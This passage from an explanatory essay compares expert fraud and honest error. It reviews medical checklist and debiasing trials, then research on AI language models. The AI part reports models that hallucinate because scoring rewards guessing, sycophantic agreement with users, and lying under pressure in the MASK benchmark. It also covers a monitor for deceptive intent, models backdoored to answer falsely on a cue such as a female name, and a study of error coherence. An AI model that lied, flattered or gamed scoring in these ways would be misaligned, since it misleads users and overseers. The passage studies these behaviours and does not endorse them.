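Some of the pilot hospitals also had more room to improve. At one of them, staff had given antibiotics on time to 30 per cent of patients before the checklist and did so for 96 per cent afterwards, while wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. At the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, one of them in Toronto, about 18 patients died before the checklist and 11 after, too few deaths to tell whether the difference was due to chance. But complications at these four hospitals fell reliably, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent,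 and Ontario as a whole did not see a similar fall.

Part of the pilot's success may have had little to do with the items on the list. At one hospital, 94 per cent of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that figure did not change, but the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The team introductions and briefings could be the reason, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings before. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were counting complications. Haynes and colleagues could not rule this out, although the results were the same whether or not an observer was in the room.

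The Ontario study also has weaknesses. Administrative records probably miss complications that a trained data collector would catch, though they seldom miss a death. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that did not use the checklist.

Other hospitals have had mixed results, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery halved, but infections overall and deaths hardly changed. Urbach told Global News that checklists are here to stay and help operating teams work together, but that he hoped his results would be a "reality check". A checklist probably helps where staff take it seriously and had been leaving out a step that matters, and does little elsewhere.

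The items on the surgical list are also easy to judge. For example, several people can see whether a sponge count is complete. A mechanic could use such a list to make sure she drains the fluid and tests the linkage, but it would not help her interpret the metal particles.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Diagnostic errors often happen because the expert never considered the patient's disease. A list of the possible causes of each symptom might bring it to mind.

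*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student watched videos of an actor playing six patients who were short of breath, ordered as many of 30 tests as they wanted, and named a diagnosis. One group did only this. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, which is a simple form of time-out. A third group did the same with a printed list of 17 diagnoses. The list contained the right answer for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned the students that it might be missing.

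| What the student had | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| An instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| The same, and a list with the right diagnosis on it | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| The same, and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The instruction to think of alternatives did not reliably change accuracy. The list improved accuracy greatly, but only when it included the correct answer. When it did not, accuracy fell from 49 to 43 per cent, which could be chance.

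If these averages hold, a list beats working unaided once it contains the right diagnosis for about one patient in five, and beats the bare instruction at about one in three. A decent list of the causes of breathlessness should easily exceed both thresholds. The risk is to patients whose disease is not on the list. Students given an incomplete list were more confident than students who worked unaided, but were right no more often. If we read the confidence scale as a probability, the unaided students were overconfident by about 10 points and those with an incomplete list by about 25. When the right diagnosis was on the list, confidence and accuracy nearly matched, but neither the student nor a client could know whether it was there.

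Kämmer and colleagues suggest an electronic list that changes with each new finding, although computer advice can also be incomplete or wrong. They cite an experiment in which correct computer readings of heart traces (electrocardiograms) improved doctors' interpretations and incorrect ones made them worse.

A list of diagnoses did not help everywhere. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, those who used a list made about as many errors as those who did not, while more advanced trainees made fewer. Results have been better where the list names features to inspect. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, earlier studies by the same group found that clinicians at all levels of experience made fewer errors in reading electrocardiograms and examining the heart when they checked their diagnoses against a list. A heart trace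 has a limited number of features, which makes checking it more like a sponge count.

### Pausing, reflecting and learning about bias

In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor stops at a set moment, such as before sending the patient home, and asks what else could explain the symptoms, which findings don't fit, and what would be the most dangerous condition to miss. A time-out needs no checklist and suits any complaint, so it would be the most convenient tool if it worked.

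O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, turned these questions into a mnemonic, SLOW, which prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking and how the findings link together, what the opposite diagnosis would be, and what the worst case is. They tested it online with doctors and students, using ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular error of reasoning. Half of the participants had to work through the four prompts after every case. They solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average, and the others solved 3.1. Given the margin of error, the prompts could have helped participants solve at most about half a case more in ten.

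This trial was weak. The researchers recruited 300 people, but most gave up after a case or two, leaving usable answers from only 76 of the 168 participants they had planned for. The people who used the mnemonic took only about two minutes longer over all ten cases, and that difference could be chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students solved the cases aloud. Those who used SLOW liked it and felt that it made them more careful, but doctors' satisfaction with a tool seems to be poor evidence that it works.

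Medical schools also teach students about biases directly. For example, students learn that people tend to stop looking once they have found one problem, and they practise searching for a second. This is called a cognitive forcing strategy because it forces students to think deliberately when they would otherwise stop at their first intuition. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave this training to 145 students during a four-week emergency medicine rotation and compared them with 46 who did not have it. Both groups then diagnosed patients on a computer. Two cases had a second problem to find, two involved an uncommon disease that a common one could hide, and two tested whether the training made students search too much. The trained students made no fewer errors. With only 46 students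 in the comparison group, the margin of error on any single case is about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Other trials of such training have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about typical errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. Their training covered only that disorder, and the written cases tested the same errors they had studied.

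In structured reflection, a doctor writes down her first diagnosis, the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those she would expect but has not found. She does the same for each alternative, then ranks them all. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed the method in experiments in which doctors re-examined written cases. Kämmer and colleagues cite one from 2008 as evidence that reflection reduces errors, at least in difficult cases. In another, from 2010, doctors in training who had recently seen one disease were more likely to misdiagnose a similar-looking case as that disease, and reflection reversed much of this effect.

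Across the pooled trials, guided reflection improves diagnosis by 0.38 of a standard deviation (margin of error 0.23 to 0.52), so the average doctor who reflects does better than about 65 per cent of doctors who don't. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, looked only at tools that a doctor could use at work, such as checklists and reflection, and excluded teaching. Across 26 studies, the average gain was 0.20 of a standard deviation (margin of error 0.10 to 0.29), which puts the average user ahead of about 58 per cent of non-users. Both gains are real but small, and they come almost entirely from written or simulated cases. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a proposal for reviewing the diagnoses of hospital patients, points out that data from real wards are scarce.

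Reflection also leaves many errors uncorrected. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, doctors working on difficult kidney cases made more accurate diagnoses after reviewing their first ideas, but about a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong, even though each case contained enough information to solve it. The study did not include a comparison group that used no strategy.

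### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why such tools help so little, because they disagree about why doctors make mistakes. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency doctor, argues that most diagnostic errors come from faulty reasoning. In his view, doctors rely mostly on fast intuition, which usually works but fails in predictable ways. They cling to their first impression, favour diseases they have seen recently, and stop looking after their first finding. If he is right, doctors who know these tendencies and slow down when one is likely to mislead them should make fewer mistakes, even without learning more medicine.

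Geoffrey Norman, a psychologist at McMaster University, and his colleagues reply that doctors err mainly because they don't know enough about the patient's disease. Slow thinking also leads to errors, and a doctor who has never learned how two illnesses differ gains nothing by pausing to choose between them. Monteiro and Norman (2013) conclude in *Diagnostic Reasoning* that slowing down and teaching students about biases have "no impact on error rates", while strategies that draw on relevant knowledge have some success.

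The two views predict different results for the same tools:

| Tool | If bias is the main cause | If missing knowledge is the main cause | What the trials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out or general prompt | Helps | Does not help | No measurable benefit |
| Training against named biases | Helps | Does not help | Mixed, with a null result for emergency medicine students |
| List of likely diagnoses | Helps a little | Helps if the answer is on it | Large gain when the answer was on it, none when it was not |
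| Structured reflection | Helps | Helps only if it brings unused knowledge to mind | Small to moderate gain |

On the whole the trials favour Norman. The tools that work best contain medical content or make the doctor go through what she knows about each disease. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, may supply the neatest evidence. They tried to protect doctors in training from the pull of a recently seen disease by teaching them the findings that separate it from similar-looking diseases. These doctors then made fewer errors of the kind that Croskerry's side calls a bias.

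Even so, the Berlin students' results show that lack of knowledge and poor judgment are hard to separate as causes of error. Of every 100 final diagnoses by students who had to write down alternatives, 47 were wrong. In about 31 of those 47, the right disease was not on the student's own list. In the other 16, the student had listed it but chosen something else, which looks like a failure of judgment. When students saw the right disease on a printed list, most of them recognized it. They knew of the disease but had not thought of it, which could be classed as either kind of error. Reflection raises the same question, since a doctor who corrects herself without new information must already have had the knowledge.

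Much of the evidence that bias is the main cause of diagnostic error comes from experts who look back at mistakes. O'Sullivan and Schofield repeat estimates that faulty thinking contributes to as many as three-quarters of errors in internal medicine. Laura Zwaan, with Norman, Sherbino and others, gave doctors accounts of how a colleague had reached a diagnosis and asked them to spot the biases. The doctors found about twice as many when the account implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they often disagreed about which biases were present. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, Sherbino declared his conflict of interest and presented the study as a challenge to the foundations of the field. The study shows that people who know how a case ended cannot reliably identify biases, but it does not show that biases are harmless.

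O'Sullivan and Schofield answer that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, so ignorance cannot explain why participants got most of them wrong. That is true of some of the ten cases. But only one participant solved the case about base rates, in which the doctor has to take account of how common a disease is, and people who have never learned that calculation will fail it however carefully they think.

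The evidence has not settled the dispute. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, published in January 2026, still attributes errors largely to bias rather than gaps in knowledge. It cites an experiment in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better on five cases designed around those biases, though the researchers did not randomly assign students to groups. Of 50 studies on teaching clinical reasoning published between 2014 and 2024, 46 reported an improvement, probably in part because studies that find no improvement are less likely to be written up.

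If Croskerry were right, a short course on biases could make any expert safer for clients in every case. If Norman is closer to the truth, experts have to learn each type of fault separately, and studying transmissions will not make a mechanic better at diagnosing brakes.

### What a willing expert needs and a cheat can fake

All these tools work by giving the expert information or attention she lacks. The mechanic who saw the leaking seal and recommended a new gearbox already had both. She can tick "other causes considered", write "leaking seal" on her list of alternatives and cross it out. If anything, the form makes her advice look more thorough to the client and to anyone who later reads the file. A list of diagnoses would have changed little in the Chinese hospitals where most needless antibiotic prescriptions stopped when they were no longer profitable.

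A shirker can fake the paperwork just as easily, and she needs no motive to cheat because faking it saves her time. The volunteers who may have clicked through the SLOW prompts had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The Berlin students took about 50 to 80 seconds longer per case with a printed list, while the public doctors in West Bengal spent 1.7 minutes on an entire visit. A doctor working at that speed would have to lengthen every visit by at least half to use the list, and under equal mark-ups nobody pays her for the extra time.

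A surgical team goes through the checklist aloud, so a surgeon who wants to skip the antibiotic question has to do it in front of a nurse and an anaesthetist. This makes omissions harder to hide, at least while the team takes the checklist seriously. A mechanic or a family doctor usually fills in the form alone.

A false tick on a checklist is written evidence of deceit, which an expert who shirks and says nothing about her methods never leaves. But the client still needs a way to find out that the tick is false, and a neatly completed checklist gives him less reason to look.

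## How training makes an AI system confidently wrong

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not profit from its answers as a mechanic profits from selling a gearbox, yet some of its answers are false and sound certain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

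Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and two of his three colleagues worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their explanation follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday that way. If a person's birthday is missing from its training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It still produces a date, because a date nearly always follows the words "was born on". Its internal probabilities may be sensible, at about 1 in 365 for each date, but the finished sentence states a single date as fact.

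Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose there are N plausible false statements. An examiner sets a quiz in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random, so each false statement makes up 1/(2N) of the quiz. She marks a statement as true if the model would write it with a probability above 1/N. Any false statement that passes is therefore at least twice as common in the model's own writing as in the quiz. True statements that fail also lead to errors. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in the training text, and nearly all of that goes to false ones. Apart from small corrections,

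share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of the quiz it gets wrong

For facts without a pattern, quiz answers are right only about half the time, so the bound approaches 100 per cent. The bound holds even if the training text is free of errors and includes many admissions of ignorance.

The theory also predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts it has seen once indicates how many others it has never seen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since the text mentions capitals often.

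Other errors occur even when the model has the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one D. V3's mistake is closer to that of a mechanic who misreads metal particles than to that of one who has never seen the gearbox.

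Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether a model may decline to answer. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that for any list of models there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one error. Their proof requires every model to answer and then constructs the correct answers to contradict it, so it gives little indication of how often a model that may abstain will err on ordinary questions. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent but argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

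### What a guess earns

Developers use post-training to remove hallucinations, but they also judge their models by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

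They propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70 per cent chance earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

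Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It is right 95 per cent of the time on 60 of them and 20 per cent of the time on the other 40.

| | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 3 |
| Score without a penalty | 65 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −40 | 48 |

For this model, separating the 60 questions from the 40 is like making a diagnosis. Right-or-wrong scoring takes away 8 points if the model acts on that separation, much as equal mark-ups leave a mechanic worse off for inspecting the gearbox. Neither the model nor the mechanic is rewarded for recognizing when they don't know.

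Unlike the mechanic, who saves two hours by guessing, a model saves nothing. Nobody at the developer has to want false answers, either, because versions of the model that guess score higher and are therefore selected. No one planned the false answers, whether or not they count as lies.

A penalty for errors also pushes the mechanic towards fitting a new gearbox in every car and the model towards answering "I don't know", because those are the safe choices. Refusing to answer usually harms the client less than an unnecessary gearbox does, but a high penalty also discourages answers that are probably right. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, for example, a model should withhold an answer that has an 85 per cent chance of being right.

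### Whether the scoring has changed

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It still finds that the vast majority of popular tests grade answers as simply right or wrong, but it notes some change. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which makes a guess worthwhile only if it has a more than 50 per cent chance of being right. OpenAI's published guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one but attach no numbers. Google, however, still used plain accuracy as a headline figure when it launched Gemini 3.

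Scoring models only by how many questions they answer correctly can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues used the same questions to test whether scoring discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. They added a simple check to four models. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. These percentages follow from the scores they report, to within about a point:

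| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who published only accuracy would look worse after adopting it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, models with the check scored higher at every penalty. This held even with no penalty, because the check then chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

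Stating the rule without adding the check helped less. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini's hardly changed. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent, and a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right. This is a direct measure of overconfidence, but the questions ask for obscure facts, such as the years when Santa Anna was vice president, and error rates are probably lower on everyday questions.

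### Calibration in later models

Post-training seems to harm calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for its older model GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were correct, but they matched less well afterwards.

For models released in 2026, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on a test called AA-Omniscience of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, so the 86 per cent cannot be a share of all questions. It is probably a share of the other 43 per cent, which the model either got wrong or declined to answer. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of all questions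 wrongly and declined to answer about 6 per cent. The website claims that GPT-5.5 gives 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but it got that figure by dividing 86 by 57, and the true ratio would be about 0.65. All three companies have since released newer models.

Results depend heavily on the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented microbes and allowed them to answer "NA". In a third of the answers, the model classified the microbe as if it existed. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, to 92 per cent for a small model in the Llama family. GPT-5 itself failed on 2.5 per cent of the names, compared with 44 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. A name that appears nowhere may be easier to recognize as unknown than a half-remembered date, and the instructions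 here invited the model to abstain.

Users may sense that the tone is too confident. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people try to provoke errors and then rate the answers from −1 to 1. The answers averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy but 0.09 for being presented without deception. The ratings are impressions, since nobody checked whether the answers were true.

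### Answers that please

Training can reward human approval as well as test scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. Raters often cannot judge whether an answer is true, much as a mechanic's clients cannot judge a diagnosis, but they can tell whether it agrees with them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and thought training was the likely cause.

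Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured the extent of sycophancy and its effect on users. The 11 models they tested affirmed what users had done 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. This is a relative increase, so if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. *Science* published the study in March 2026. Business Standard reports the final figure as 49 per cent and the number of participants as 2,405, up from 1,604 in the preprint.

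In one of the experiments, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In Hubbard's study, Californian drivers likewise tended to return to the firm that had passed their car. A developer that trains on ratings or tracks how many people return will therefore tend to reward agreement, even if no one intends to mislead users.

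Advice about personal conflicts seldom has one right answer, so affirming the user is not always an error. A test called ELEPHANT therefore presents models with each side of the same dispute. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of cases, so their verdict often depended on who was asking.

A friendly manner can also reduce accuracy when no user rates anything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on them. They then asked the original and the warm versions questions with checkable answers:

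| Questions about | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models were wrong on between 4 and 35 per cent of questions, depending on the task. Controlling for model and task, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits some conditions but not this average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. It shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

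Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. A control experiment supports this explanation. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Retraining alone therefore did not cause the extra errors, though the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

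The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. A developer could easily overlook the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

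## Whether fraud and honest error can be told apart in AI systems

The mechanic who saw the leaking seal and recommended a new gearbox committed fraud, while the one who misread the metal particles made an honest error. An AI system's wrong answers can be sorted the same way only if the system has beliefs and can give answers that depart from them for some purpose. A mechanic has beliefs and purposes even when nobody can prove them, but it is not obvious that a language model has either.

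*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" (quotation marks in the original) to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. These definitions are close to fraud and honest error, although the definition of dishonesty leaves out purpose. Researchers can sometimes read a model's assessment from its internal workings. Where they cannot tell what it assesses as true, Song and colleagues concede that honesty is "operationally undefined".

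DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The model had no settled belief about the date, so none of its answers contradicted one. A mechanic who named a different fault each time, without a settled belief about the fault, would still be committing fraud because she would know she was making them up. A model may also have some internal signal that it doesn't know the answer, since many wrong answers disappeared when Kalai and colleagues made models check themselves. But without that check, any such signal had little effect on what the models told the user.

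### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a language model believes with what it says, much as health economists use vignettes and undercover patients to compare what doctors know with what they do. They define inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that someone accept it as true. They treat the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief, provided that it gives the same answer when asked again.

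They wrote 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state a falsehood. Some ask for a text meant for an audience, such as a press statement. Each turns on a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. After the model has responded, the researchers ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model reads off the claim in each answer, and a program compares them:

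| Answer to the neutral questions | Same claim under pressure | Different claim under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | Lie |
| False | Honest error | Lie, even if the new claim happens to be true |
| Changes from one attempt to the next | No belief, so neither | No belief, so neither |

An evasive response under pressure doesn't count as a lie either.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models released up to early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the situations, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or lacked a stable belief in at least 27 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). These models therefore made fewer honest errors but did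 not lie less, which would be hard to explain if lying and honest error were the same failing.

The lie rates are less precise than they look. The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86 per cent of 150 examples, so the gap of 1.4 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B means little. The test also infers intent to deceive from the situation and doesn't check for it separately. When a model writes a misleading press statement at a user's request, it deceives the public on the user's behalf, whereas the driver who pays for a gearbox he doesn't need is himself deceived. Cases where a model lies to the user are closer to fraud by an expert, but the overall rates combine both kinds.

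A system might also feign incompetence by giving the same false answer to the neutral questions as it gives under pressure, and the test would then wrongly classify the answer as an honest error.

### Belief and commitment

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, look for an intent to mislead as well as a departure from what the model believes. A second model, GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, the first model's written reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. It flags a response only if it finds sufficient evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. A wrong answer is not enough, and neither is a deceptive plan that the first model considered and dropped. The monitor scored 0.92 for agreement with human annotators, where 1 would be a perfect match.

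Three newer models whose weights are public responded to 334 of the MASK situations without any instruction to lie. The monitor flagged 27 per cent of responses from Qwen3-32B, 22 per cent from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8 per cent from GPT-OSS-20B. These figures don't show that newer models lie less than GPT-4o did, because the monitor requires more evidence than a mismatch between two answers and was applied to only part of the original set.

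Asad and colleagues also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely its answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). A sincere expert's two ratings roughly agree. But the mechanic who saw the leaking seal would put the chance that the car needs a new gearbox near zero, yet could defend recommending one at length.

Belief and commitment diverged in the same way in the models' reports. When the researchers told Qwen to answer a set of ethical dilemmas falsely while seeming honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When they also told it to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief remained low, at 0.05. The pattern also appeared without an instruction to lie. In all eight comparisons for Qwen and GLM, average commitment exceeded average belief by 0.03 to 0.31 in the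 flagged answers and was lower than belief in the others.

Low reported belief was the better warning sign. In randomly chosen pairs of one flagged and one unflagged answer, the flagged answer had the lower reported belief 72 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers later showed the models their own answers without the original instructions, the models still rated the flagged ones at 0.16 to 0.56 and the others at about 0.8. This is evidence that the models were not merely staying in a role that called for lying.

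Clients do not see whether an AI system rates its own answer as true. When human readers compared two deceptive answers to the same question, they said in 78 per cent of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. An answer's persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to whether the system rates it as true.

Confidence scores do not always separate a model's false answers from its true ones. Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Without the cue, these models were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When the message contained a female name, versions of Gemma and Qwen answered falsely but put their chance of being right at 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen version, none of the confidence scores separated false answers from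 true ones much better than chance.

The two methods would classify such an answer differently. Judged by reported belief, it is an honest error, because the model rates what it wrote as true. If the name appeared only in the pressure situation, the model would answer MASK's neutral questions correctly, and its false answer would count as a lie. With a mechanic, we would assume one verdict was mistaken, because we expect her to have a single opinion about the gearbox. The model's opinion, however, may depend on whether the person asking is called Anna.

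A human expert commits fraud only if she knows at the time that she is deceiving, and it is also unclear whether a model knows this while it deceives. In a further experiment, Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. The trained model correctly identified 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive responses as deceptive, but when asked which of two responses it would be more likely to give, it picked the deceptive one far more often than before. Tools that read the model's internal state could detect this recognition when the model looked back at a response, but Asad and colleagues found no evidence that it was active while the model was writing.

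### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The third approach leaves belief aside and looks for a purpose in the pattern of mistakes. A system that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, and one that merely slips should not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

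error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is called incoherence. The following examples use the Brier score, one of several error measures, on a question with four options of which A is correct. A wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0.

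| Answers in 100 attempts | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 of each | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 70 A, 10 each of B, C and D | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

In Anthropic's summary of the study, a share of 100 per cent means that errors are random. But a model that guesses blindly reaches only 50 per cent on this measure. The share is highest for a model that is usually right and makes errors in no particular direction.

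Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain the trend, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than the median scattered much more but were about as accurate. Raising the amount of reasoning through the developers' own settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced scatter for all but Claude Sonnet 4.

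Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. They conclude that the failures of very capable systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This would make honest error the more likely diagnosis when an AI adviser goes wrong on a hard case. But consistent errors are weak evidence of purpose, and inconsistent errors are weak evidence of its absence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition, as is a rock. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" every time without pursuing any goal. A mechanic who has learned the wrong lesson about metal particles will also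 make the same honest mistake on every car.

Deliberate errors can also be inconsistent. A garage that overcharges one customer in five, whenever it thinks it can get away with it, would show high variance. The critique adds that the study nearly assumes away scheming systems, and the study's tasks, most of which have a checkable right answer, gave a model little to gain from deception. In a reply, someone who appears to have worked on the study agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for very advanced systems. A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not settle the study's conclusion.

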